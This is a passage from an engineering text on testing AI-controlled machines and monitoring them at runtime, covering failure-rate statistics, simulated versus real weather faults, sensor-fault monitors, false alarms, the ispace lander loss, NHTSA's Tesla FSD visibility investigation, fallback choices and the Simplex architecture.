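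To save time on the road, the testers started at the highest severity and tried milder ones only after a failure. This works if a stronger disturbance is always worse. In the recording, however, a filter that reduces images to outlines caused larger errors at its milder settings. The car passed with this filter at the highest setting, so the testers didn't drive it at the milder ones.

*Safe2Drive* (2026) compared two driving models in simulation. On stormy nights, lane errors and collisions with roadside objects rose sharply for the camera-only model, but not for the model that also used lidar and radar. Neither model braked steadily for a child who was visible to the cameras before the impact, so better sensing would not have been enough.

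Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, trained a separate detector for each density of simulated fog. In very heavy fog, the specialised detector raised the share of objects detected from 7.6% to 23.2%. It still missed more than three-quarters of the objects, so very heavy fog should stay outside the operating limits of a car that relies on this detector.

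### What a passed test shows

If a controller passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, a result called the rule of three. This approximation is too high for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that 20 successes leave an exact limit of about 14%. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that further training on disturbed images helped their steering network in real rain and glare, but they drove each condition only three times, and even three successes would leave a limit of 63%.

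One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then change the controller to fix the problem, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

A 1% limit on crashes in fault injection tests is stricter than it sounds, because it applies only when a sensor has failed. If the altimeter fails once in 1,000 flying hours and at most 1% of those failures lead to a crash, this fault causes at most one crash per 100,000 hours. This calculation requires a good estimate of the altimeter's failure rate, and injected faults that resemble real ones.

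The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. Cui and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their average success at the middle fault size from 168,000 episodes. Treating every episode as independent gave a range of 76.5–76.9%. Accounting for the episodes coming from only 40 tasks gave 74.2–78.9%, about 12 times as wide, so the 168,000 episodes held about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Similarly, if 300 test drives take place in ten storms and all the drives in a storm tend to end alike, they provide little more information than ten trials. Even if all ten trials succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

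The limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so three hundred successful landings in drizzle do not set a limit for hail, or for drizzle with a dirty lens.

### How closely simulated faults match real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel in a street scene. They scored the networks on ordinary photographs with computer-generated effects and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average score over all the artificial effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real photographs. The correlation between artificial and real conditions was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. Scores under artificial changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.27 with scores on real night photographs. Artificial frost predicted performance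 in real fog better than artificial fog did.

A high correlation means networks that do well in artificial snow also tend to do well in real snow. This helps an engineer choose between two networks, but it doesn't show that either is good enough, because real snow could reduce every network's accuracy far more than artificial snow does.

Computing time also limits realism. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two physics-based snow simulations that took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, but their road test allowed only 0.2 seconds. On the car, they used a simpler method that deletes points at random, keeping a fraction e^(−αd) of those at distance d. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points remain at 10 metres and 37% at 50 metres. This reproduces the loss of range but not the effect of wet snow stuck to the sensor, which would block the same part of the view in every scan.

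A rain simulator's setting may not match the rain that reaches the sensor. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor rain facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. It also describes an experiment at another site in which a lidar lost points as the rain grew heavier but regained some at the highest setting, apparently because the nozzles and drop sizes had changed. Engineers should measure the rain along the sensor's line of sight and record that figure, because otherwise a car tested at 31 mm per hour could be approved for 50.

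Engineers can keep failed parts and use them to check simulated faults against real ones. For example, they can put a thermometer that drifted in service back into the cooling plant under supervision. The plant should behave as it did in the simulation, and if it doesn't, the simulation is incomplete.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of software, sensors and conditions tested. A software update can invalidate it, as happened with the Amazon drones. So can a new sensor with the same part number, if its calibration or mounting differs. A new site can have dust or salt that the old one lacked, and a new season can bring low sun. Recalibration changes the readings the controller relies on. Retraining can improve performance on one fault and worsen it on another, so engineers have to repeat the tests that the old version passed as well as the one it failed.

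*Physical AI* recommends retesting in stages. A new version first goes through simulation and tests on the machine's computers, then supervised trials on a few machines while others keep running the old version for comparison. Engineers set the pass criteria beforehand and report results separately for each hardware configuration, because a better average across a fleet can hide a decline on one type of gripper.

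Some changes call for a repair instead of a new model. The survey warns, "Retraining on every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine." Its example is a loose camera mount. If a car's camera has turned 5 degrees to one side, objects 10 metres ahead appear shifted by about 0.9 metres. A retrained network can learn to cancel the shift, and the car will drive normally again. But the mount is still loose, and the steering errors that might have led someone to inspect it have gone. When a mechanic eventually straightens the camera and tightens the mount, the network will still apply its correction and steer wrongly in the other direction.

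Before collecting new training data, engineers should check the sensor against a reference and inspect the machine. If both are sound and the controller still fails, for example on a kind of object missing from its training data, more data may be the right fix. The final trials then need examples that were not used in the retraining, because a network can do well on the failures it was retrained on and still fail on new ones.

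## Detecting bad readings and unfamiliar conditions during operation

Engineers can test only for the faults and weather they think of, so they also need a way to detect trouble while the machine is running. A runtime monitor runs beside the controller and checks whether the controller's inputs or outputs can be trusted. Most monitors reduce the readings to a single number and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold.

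The table lists the main kinds from simplest to most complex. It shows which problems each can catch in a cooling plant whose training data stop at 40°C and whose operating envelope ends at 38°C.

| Check | Air at 47°C, reading right | Mild air, reading −60°C | Air at 30°C, reading 22°C | Air at 47°C, reading stuck at 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Yes, with a limit at 38°C | Yes | Only at the moment the reading jumps | Yes, with a limit at 38°C |
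| Vote among three thermometers | No | Yes | Yes, unless two are wrong | Only if the other two can read above 40°C |
| Residual from physics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the physics still holds at 47°C |
| Cumulative sum of residuals | No | Yes | Yes, even if the error grew slowly | Yes, if the physics still holds at 47°C |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) score | Yes | Yes | Only if other inputs contradict the reading | Only if the inputs together look unusual |

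### Range and rate limits

A range limit requires each reading x to lie between a minimum and a maximum. A rate limit compares it with the previous reading:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| ≤ rΔt + m

Here r is the fastest physically possible rate of change, Δt is the time between readings and m is an allowance for noise. If the air can warm by 6°C an hour and the thermometer reports once a minute, rΔt is only 0.1°C. Ordinary noise could exceed that every few minutes, so the engineers might set m at 0.7°C. The check catches a sudden drop from 30°C to 22°C but misses a thermometer drifting by half a degree a minute.

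The plant needs two range limits on the same thermometer. A reading of −60°C means the thermometer is broken, while a reading of 39°C probably means the day is hot and the controller has reached the edge of its tested range. Engineers can also catch a stuck sensor with a simple alarm that goes off if the reading hasn't changed at all for, say, ten minutes.

Rate limits can catch false values that a range limit would pass. The lidar reading on Amazon's drones probably fell from around 200 feet to near zero between one reading and the next, which is faster than any drone can descend. However, a rate limit detects only the jump. If the false reading then stays constant, every later comparison passes, so the software has to record that it rejected the sensor and determine when to accept it again.

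### A Moon lander that rejected a correct altitude

The Japanese company ispace lost a lander on 26 April 2023 because the lander's software rejected a working altimeter. The lander had no AI. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a cliff about 3 km high on the rim of a crater. The difference between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the designers had expected, so the software classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on.

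The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then apparently fell to the surface. Mehta likewise reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder had measured the change in elevation correctly.

The cliff explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error. The rest may have built up because the lander was estimating its altitude without altimeter corrections, but ispace's account does not cover this.

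The designers had reasonably included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter, but their expected altitudes were the weak point. ispace changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and it found that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

A similar disagreement arose on Schiaparelli, but its software accepted the radar reading after a few seconds and combined it with a badly wrong estimate of the lander's tilt. In both landers, the altimeter was right and the software's estimate was wrong. A check that compares one sensor with one estimate can't determine which one is wrong.

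One remedy is to let the permitted difference grow with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the uncertainty increases by 10 metres for every second without an accepted reading, and the software accepts any reading within three times the uncertainty. After 100 seconds, it would accept a reading that differs from the estimate by 3 km. It would also accept readings from a broken altimeter, so the software should check how the rejected readings change over time. If they fall smoothly at the lander's known rate of descent, the altimeter is probably working. Agreement with a second altimeter of a different type would be better evidence.

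### Voting among three sensors

With two thermometers, the software can detect a disagreement but can't resolve it. With three, it can use the median and flag any thermometer that differs from the median by more than a set amount d:

|xᵢ − median(x₁, x₂, x₃)| > d

If three thermometers read 22, 30 and 30.4°C, the median is 30°C and the first reading is 8°C below it. The controller can keep running on the median while someone replaces the faulty thermometer.

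The usual calculation of voting's reliability assumes that sensors fail independently. If each of three thermometers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at a given time, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. But if 5% of each thermometer's failures have a cause that affects all three, the chance of a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, about 17 times as large. Mounting one of the three on another wall or buying it from another manufacturer might reduce this risk, while adding a fourth identical thermometer would hardly change it.

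Engineers can also check AI models against each other. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle with one monitor that looks for inconsistencies between different perception models and another that flags unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in an initial evaluation, but it was only qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a fallback. Models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

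### Residuals from physics

A physical law can take the place of a second sensor. In a tank with a constant cross-section A, the level should change by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by A, so the residual is

r = (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) − (q_in − q_out)Δt / A

If A is 2 square metres, the inflow is 0.5 cubic metres a minute and the outflow is 0.3, the level should rise by 0.1 metres a minute, or 1 metre in ten minutes. If the gauge shows a fall of 5 cm over those ten minutes, the residual is −1.05 metres. At Texas City, no screen showed this difference between the measured and expected change in level.

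Flow meters have errors too. If both of these meters can be wrong by 2%, the calculated level can drift from the true one by almost half a metre in an hour. The monitor therefore has to restart the balance regularly or use a wider threshold for longer periods.

The residual also doesn't show which instrument is faulty. With a second level gauge, engineers can calculate three residuals: the balance against the first gauge, the balance against the second, and the first gauge against the second. A fault in the first gauge disturbs both residuals that use it and leaves the balance against the second gauge near zero. If both balances are off but the gauges agree, the cause is a faulty flow meter or a leak.

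In the cold store, a heat balance can expose the drifting thermometer even though the controller holds the display at 4°C. Dividing the heat that the compressor removes by the walls' heat-transfer coefficient K gives the difference between the outside and inside temperatures, so

inside temperature implied by the heat = outside temperature − heat removed / K

On day 60, with 20°C outside, the compressor removes enough heat to keep the inside 10°C cooler than the outside. The implied inside temperature is therefore 10°C, and the residual is 10 − 4 = 6°C. The balance also detects the fault when the surroundings have warmed to 26°C and the compressor's effort alone no longer reveals it. The difference is then 16°C, so the implied temperature is again 10°C and the residual is still 6°C.

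### Adding up small errors

A residual of half a degree on one day could be noise, but half a degree every day for three weeks is probably a fault. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The running sum S starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a level h. The test subtracts an allowance k from every residual r to keep ordinary noise from adding up. If r averages 0.5, k is 0.25 and h is 5, S grows by an average of 0.25 per sample and reaches h after about 5 / 0.25 = 20 samples. A second sum with the sign of r reversed catches errors in the other direction.

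If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 2 on each residual would take an average of about 740 samples to detect the same constant error of 0.5. It would also give more false alarms than the cumulative sum.

The test's false alarm rate depends heavily on the amount of noise. A standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 140,000 samples when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one in about 140 when the standard deviation is 1 and the settings are the same. If the test runs once a day, the average time between false alarms falls from nearly four centuries to less than five months, so engineers should measure the noise before they choose k and h.

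In the cold store, the thermometer's error grows by 0.1°C a day. With one residual a day, the same settings and no noise, S passes 5 on day 13. The store is then at 5.3°C, whereas without a monitor it reached 10°C by day 60. A daily test is often enough for slow faults, and it gives far fewer chances for a false alarm than a test that runs every second.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The checks so far mostly look for false readings. OOD scores instead measure how much an input differs from the training data.

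The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, taking into account how the readings usually vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which ones rise and fall together. If the readings are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of each reading's squared distance from its average, with distances measured in standard deviations.

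The earlier data centre, which moves heavy computing to the night, shows why the correlation matters. Suppose its temperature and computing load have a correlation of −0.8. An hour with the temperature two standard deviations above average and the load two below has a D² of 4.4. If both are two standard deviations above average, D² is 40. If the data followed a bell curve, only about 1% of normal hours would exceed 9.2. Separate limits on temperature and load treat both hours the same, but the Mahalanobis distance is much larger for the second hour, because the logs contain no hours with both high temperature and high load.

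The disagreement within an ensemble of networks can also serve as a score. For M networks that each output a number f, it is the variance of their outputs:

s(x) = (1/M) Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

For classifiers, engineers can measure disagreement between networks by subtracting the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If one network assigns 100% probability to the road being clear and another assigns 100% to it being blocked, the average is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement score is 1 bit. If both networks predict 50:50 for an ambiguous image, the score is zero because their predictions match. The tests by Rocha and colleagues showed that low disagreement is only weak evidence that an input is safe.

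A third score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it only on normal data, and the score is the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂, ‖x − x̂‖². The score is usually larger for inputs unlike the training data, because the network hasn't learned to compress them.

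Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, extended this idea to predictions over time. They trained a network on a robot's successful runs to predict the next camera images and joint positions from recent ones and the robot's commands. One score was the difference between the prediction and what happened, and another was the network's uncertainty. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the uncertainty was generally higher when the researchers changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. On recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre, the method detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters.

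A prediction error of this kind is a residual from a network that learned the physics from data. It can catch a false reading that looks normal if the reading is inconsistent with what the robot just did. In new conditions, it is less dependable than a residual based on a written equation, because the network has to extrapolate.

### What no score on the input can detect

A score calculated from a temperature reading alone cannot distinguish a false 22°C from a true one, because the input is the same number in both cases. A larger network or more training data cannot change this. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score that includes the other sensors can sometimes tell them apart, but not if the whole set of readings matches a normal day.

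The same input can also come from either familiar or unfamiliar conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) repeats an earlier result that perfect detection is impossible in general when this happens. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method works well for every possible problem, and the paper extends this theorem to OOD detection.

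*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example in which the overlap between normal and abnormal inputs can be calculated. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags everything above 1.64 and misses 36% of the abnormal inputs. A detector designed without information about where the abnormal inputs lie can only flag rare values on both sides, and it misses 48% at the same false-alarm rate. It flags −2, which is almost certainly normal, but passes 1.5, which is 2.7 times as likely to be abnormal as normal if the two kinds are equally common.

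Li and colleagues mainly criticise monitors that use a trained classifier's internal signals or confidence. Training a network to distinguish cats, aeroplanes and trucks does not require it to learn what separates a cat from a dog. When they showed such a network images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance of its internal signals distinguished them from the training classes barely better than chance. In tests on 14 larger image networks, scores based on the networks' outputs missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

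More training data does not necessarily help. Training an ensemble on more normal data makes its members agree more, even on inputs that none of them was trained on. Training on examples of unfamiliar images improved detection of most other new kinds of object, but in one test it also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A similar trade-off might not make a car safer if it detected fog more reliably but drove worse in drizzle.

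These results come mostly from classifiers of internet photographs. A cooling plant with six sensors can compute the Mahalanobis distance directly from its readings, so the result doesn't depend on what a classifier learned, but the overlap problem remains.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also proves a limit on monitors that adjust their threshold as the weather and the equipment change. Suppose 5% of normal readings used to score above the threshold, and now 14.5% of all readings do. The normal readings may have shifted harmlessly, or they may be unchanged while 10% of all readings are now faulty, with scores like those of the most unusual 5% of normal readings. These two situations can produce exactly the same data, so no method that uses only the scores can tell them apart, and someone has to check a sample of the equipment. If 10% of readings are faulty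 and the monitor raises its threshold until only 5% of readings trigger it, it catches only about a third of the faults.

### How monitors perform on roads, runways and robots

How well a monitor detects fog depends as much on the type of monitor as on the severity of the fog. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested a monitor based on how common a road image's features were in the training data. It detected light fog poorly, because light fog looks much like the training images, and it improved as the fog did more harm. This is fairly reassuring, because the monitor was weakest when the fog did the least harm.

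*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a different kind of monitor on driving models that explain their decisions in words. The monitor compared a model's explanation of a clean image with its explanation of the same image after fog or noise was added, and raised an alarm if the wording changed. It became less reliable as the fog thickened, catching 76.5% of unsafe outputs in light fog and 60% in heavy fog, while false alarms rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. With severe noise, the explanations often stayed coherent while the planned path was wrong. These results are optimistic for a car on the road, which has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with.

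In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating limits. The second compared four properties of the image, such as its brightness and number of edges, with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual signals inside the network. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The following figures are calculated from their results.

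| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Signals inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch 40.8% of the errors, so catching nearly half is only a small improvement. The first two monitors did little better than chance on these images, partly because they have another purpose, which is to keep the network inside its tested conditions even when it would have worked correctly outside them. The image monitor was also deliberately simple, and the test counted a slightly misplaced runway as an error. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

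On altered images, the image-property monitor did much better than the monitor inside the network. In the thickest simulated fog, it caught 96% of the errors, but it rejected 95% of the images, and the network was right about most of those. The monitor inside the network caught only 27% of the errors in this fog and 6% under the strongest noise. Each monitor missed about 84% of the errors under a medium blur like frosted glass. An operator who expects dirty lenses should test the monitor on images taken through them.

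### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Many recent robot monitors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that limits the rate of false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Engineers collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor and record the highest score in each. They sort these maxima and choose the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

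where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a run and the brackets mean rounding up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs and α = 5%. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold was the highest of the 19 maxima.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the earlier 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 20. Using the maximum over the whole run matters because a threshold that is right 95% of the time at each step would almost certainly raise a false alarm somewhere in a run of a thousand steps.

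A stricter target needs more successful runs, at least 99 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 9,999 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The 5% rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have collected. For any one set, there is about a one in seven chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

The method uses only successful runs, so it gives no information about missed failures. Even a monitor that produces random scores can meet the false-alarm target exactly. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during the run, which can suit a task where some steps are naturally more erratic than others. It leaves out the small correction for sample size, so it treats the resulting error rate as approximate.

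The guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same between calibration and use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this assumption, and Ward and colleagues list sensor drift, worn hardware and changes in the environment or the operators' behaviour as ways it can fail. A cooling plant calibrated on 19 days in April may raise false alarms throughout July. The threshold is therefore least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions that the monitor is supposed to detect.

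*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate far above the expected one. Every monitor's threshold was set at the 90th percentile of the maxima from calibration runs, so about 10% of successful test runs should have triggered an alarm. In the real-world tests, one of the older monitors flagged about 60% of successful runs. Either too few calibration runs or a change in conditions could produce this result.

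### The cost of false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a monitor runs often. A monitor that runs once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 checks gives about nine false alarms a day. A fleet of 1,000 machines, each with one such monitor, would have more than 8,600 a day.

Suppose a monitor checks the sensor readings once a second and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 checks. If a real fault occurs once in 100 days and the monitor always catches it, there are 864 false alarms for each real one. Each alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real, so operators will probably stop investigating them. To reduce false alarms to one a month, the monitor can raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 2.6 million checks.

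A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. Real noise lasts longer than a second, so one false alarm makes another more likely at the next check. If that chance is 50%, requiring three in a row only reduces false alarms from nearly nine a day to about two. If successive checks were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 30,000 years. Waiting also delays the response, and a car at 40 mph travels another 36 metres in two seconds.

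Evaluating a monitor therefore requires at least three figures: how often it raises false alarms, how many failures it misses, and how early it detects the rest. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the chance of any alarm during a successful run, and detection time as the average time of the alarm in failed runs that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold generally improves detection but increases false alarms. Detection time alone is misleading, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has a perfect score. For this reason, the study of generalist robot policies ranks monitors by speed only if they catch at least 40% of failures and raise no alarm in at least 40% of successful runs. These minimums are for a research comparison and would be far too low for a machine near people.

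### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to see the road and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor misses poor visibility or warns too late. This would be the opposite of the failure on ispace's lander, whose software rejected a correct altitude reading.

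The investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 there were nine crashes, still with one death, and the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and is required before NHTSA can seek a recall.

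NHTSA's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), found that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Dust can hide a car and leave an image that looks like an empty, hazy road, so a monitor that uses only the same cameras may detect little wrong.

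Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it. An earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it, and the analysis implies that Tesla did not expect the update to make a difference in the other six.

Nine crashes don't show how often the monitor fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it has worked when the cars drove into glare or fog. The crash count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

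NHTSA asked for the missing figures on 2 July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and missed detections for two versions of the monitor, along with their thresholds. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver, how much data the monitor was trained on, and how many of the training examples contain fog, glare or dust. A monitor trained on data has its own tested range, and a buyer could ask any supplier the same questions.

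Two of the questions concern false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Making the alert less noticeable reduces the annoyance of false alarms but also makes drivers more likely to overlook a real one.

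Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December there was no report of a recall or of NHTSA closing the investigation.

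## Choosing what the machine does when the controller cannot be trusted

An alarm only helps if the machine then does something safer. A machine's fallback is what it does once its controller is no longer trusted. Engineers must choose the fallback before the machine goes into service, because in an emergency there may be only seconds to act. The choice depends mostly on the equipment, since a conveyor belt is safe as soon as it stops but a drone falls if its motors stop.

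### Six fallbacks

| Fallback | Equipment it suits | A case where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Slow equipment with a short gap in its readings, such as a cooling plant that loses a thermometer for a minute | A car keeps its steering angle as the road begins to bend |
| Ignore one sensor | Machines with another way to measure the same thing | ispace's lander rejected a working altimeter and tried to land 5 km above the Moon |
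| Limit the actuators | A robot arm near people, which can do its job slowly | A cap on fan speed overheats the servers on the hottest day |
| Switch to a simple, proven controller | Aircraft and plants that have to keep running | The simple controller reads the same faulty sensor |
| Stop | Conveyor belts, saws, and robot arms with brakes that hold them in place | A drone is in the air, a car is in a live lane, or a plant is cooling servers that are still running |
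| Call a person | Slow processes with trained staff nearby | Amazon's drones hit the ground less than four seconds after their motors stopped |

Most machines need several fallback actions in sequence, because each works only for a limited time. If a car at speed v holds its wheel straight while the road bends with radius R, then after t seconds it is about (vt)²/(2R) off course. At 40 mph (18 metres a second) on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, that is 0.4 metres after half a second and 6.5 metres after two seconds. The car could therefore hold its steering through a half-second gap in the camera images, then slow down using its other sensors, and then pull over. Stopping in the lane would come last, because it can block traffic, as stopped Waymo taxis did in San Francisco.

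The same reasoning applies to calling a person. If a server room is at 25°C, must stay below 35°C and warms by 2°C a minute without cooling, a technician has five minutes to restore it. If the technician needs fifteen, the plant must be able to keep the room below 35°C by itself until then.

### The Simplex design

Runtime assurance is the general name for methods that let an unproven controller run a machine under the protection of a simpler safeguard. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that operates a switch between them. In each control cycle:

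1. The advanced controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The backup works out its own command, so that it is ready to take over.
3. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the machine.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from there without breaking a safety limit.
5. If it could, the proposed command goes to the actuators. If not, the backup takes control.
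6. The backup keeps control until the machine is well inside its limits and the conditions for returning control are met.

Because of step 4, the switch happens while the machine is still safe. The states from which the backup can recover are called its region of attraction, and they depend on more than distance from a limit. The backup may be able to recover a delivery robot half a metre from the edge of the pavement if the robot is facing inwards, but not if it is driving outwards at full speed.

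The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the backup only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. A driverless taxi's backup needs to stay in lane, brake and reach the hard shoulder, but it doesn't need to find the passenger's address. Because it has so little to do, the backup is small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly.

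Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup, the monitor and the switch work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach that does not assume the backup is safe. The software checks each new backup plan during operation and keeps the most recent safe one to return to. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such a design prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. This approach allows more capable backups, but the checks must finish in time on the aircraft's own computer, and their reliability depends on how accurately the software models the aircraft's motion.

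### Working out when to switch

Suppose the temperature in a server room rises by 2°C a minute after the controller fails, and the limit is 35°C. Detecting the problem takes one minute and starting the backup takes another minute and a half. The room warms by 2 × 2.5 = 5°C in that time, so the process has to begin by 30°C:

switching temperature = limit − rate of rise × (detection time + starting time)

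If the monitor's threshold is 30°C, the alarm comes at 32°C and the backup is running at 35°C. If an engineer set the threshold at 34°C, thinking one degree was a reasonable margin, the temperature would peak at 39°C or higher.

Even a 30°C threshold leaves no room for error. If the backup takes another minute to slow the rise evenly to zero, the room warms by a further 1°C. If the thermometer can also read 1°C too low, the threshold should be 28°C.

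A low threshold causes unnecessary switches if the room often reaches 28°C in normal use. One solution is to start the backup faster. Keeping its pumps running at low power might cut its starting time from 90 seconds to 30, which would allow a threshold 2°C higher. Another is to use the measured rate of rise, so that a room warming by only 1°C a minute can go 2.5°C higher before the switch. But noise affects a measured rate more than a measured temperature. If two readings a minute apart can each be wrong by 0.2°C, the rate can be wrong by 0.4°C a minute and the predicted temperature by 1°C.

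### A backup that reads the same faulty sensor

All of this assumes the temperature reading is roughly right. If the thermometer reads 3°C too low, a 30°C threshold triggers when the room is actually at 33°C, and the room reaches 38°C before the backup is running. If the reading is stuck at 25°C, the backup never starts.

Even a backup that starts gives no protection if it uses the same wrong reading as the controller. In the cold store with the drifting thermometer, a backup that held the display at 4°C would also leave the air at 10°C. This would happen even with a simple, well-proven backup, because the proof only covers what it does with a correct reading.

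The backup therefore needs another source of information. The most obvious is a second thermometer of a different make, mounted elsewhere. The backup could also set the compressor from the outdoor temperature alone, using the known heat leakage through the walls. At 20°C outside, it would remove the heat that leaks in across a 16°C difference, and at 26°C, across a 22°C difference. This would not correct for an open door or a delivery of warm goods, but it would be better than a six-degree error until a technician arrived.

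Engineers can check for shared sensors by tracing the monitor's and the backup's inputs back to the hardware. The trace should include calculated values, such as Schiaparelli's altitude estimate, because two controllers that use the same estimate depend on the same sensors even if neither reads them directly.

### Preventing the machine from switching back and forth

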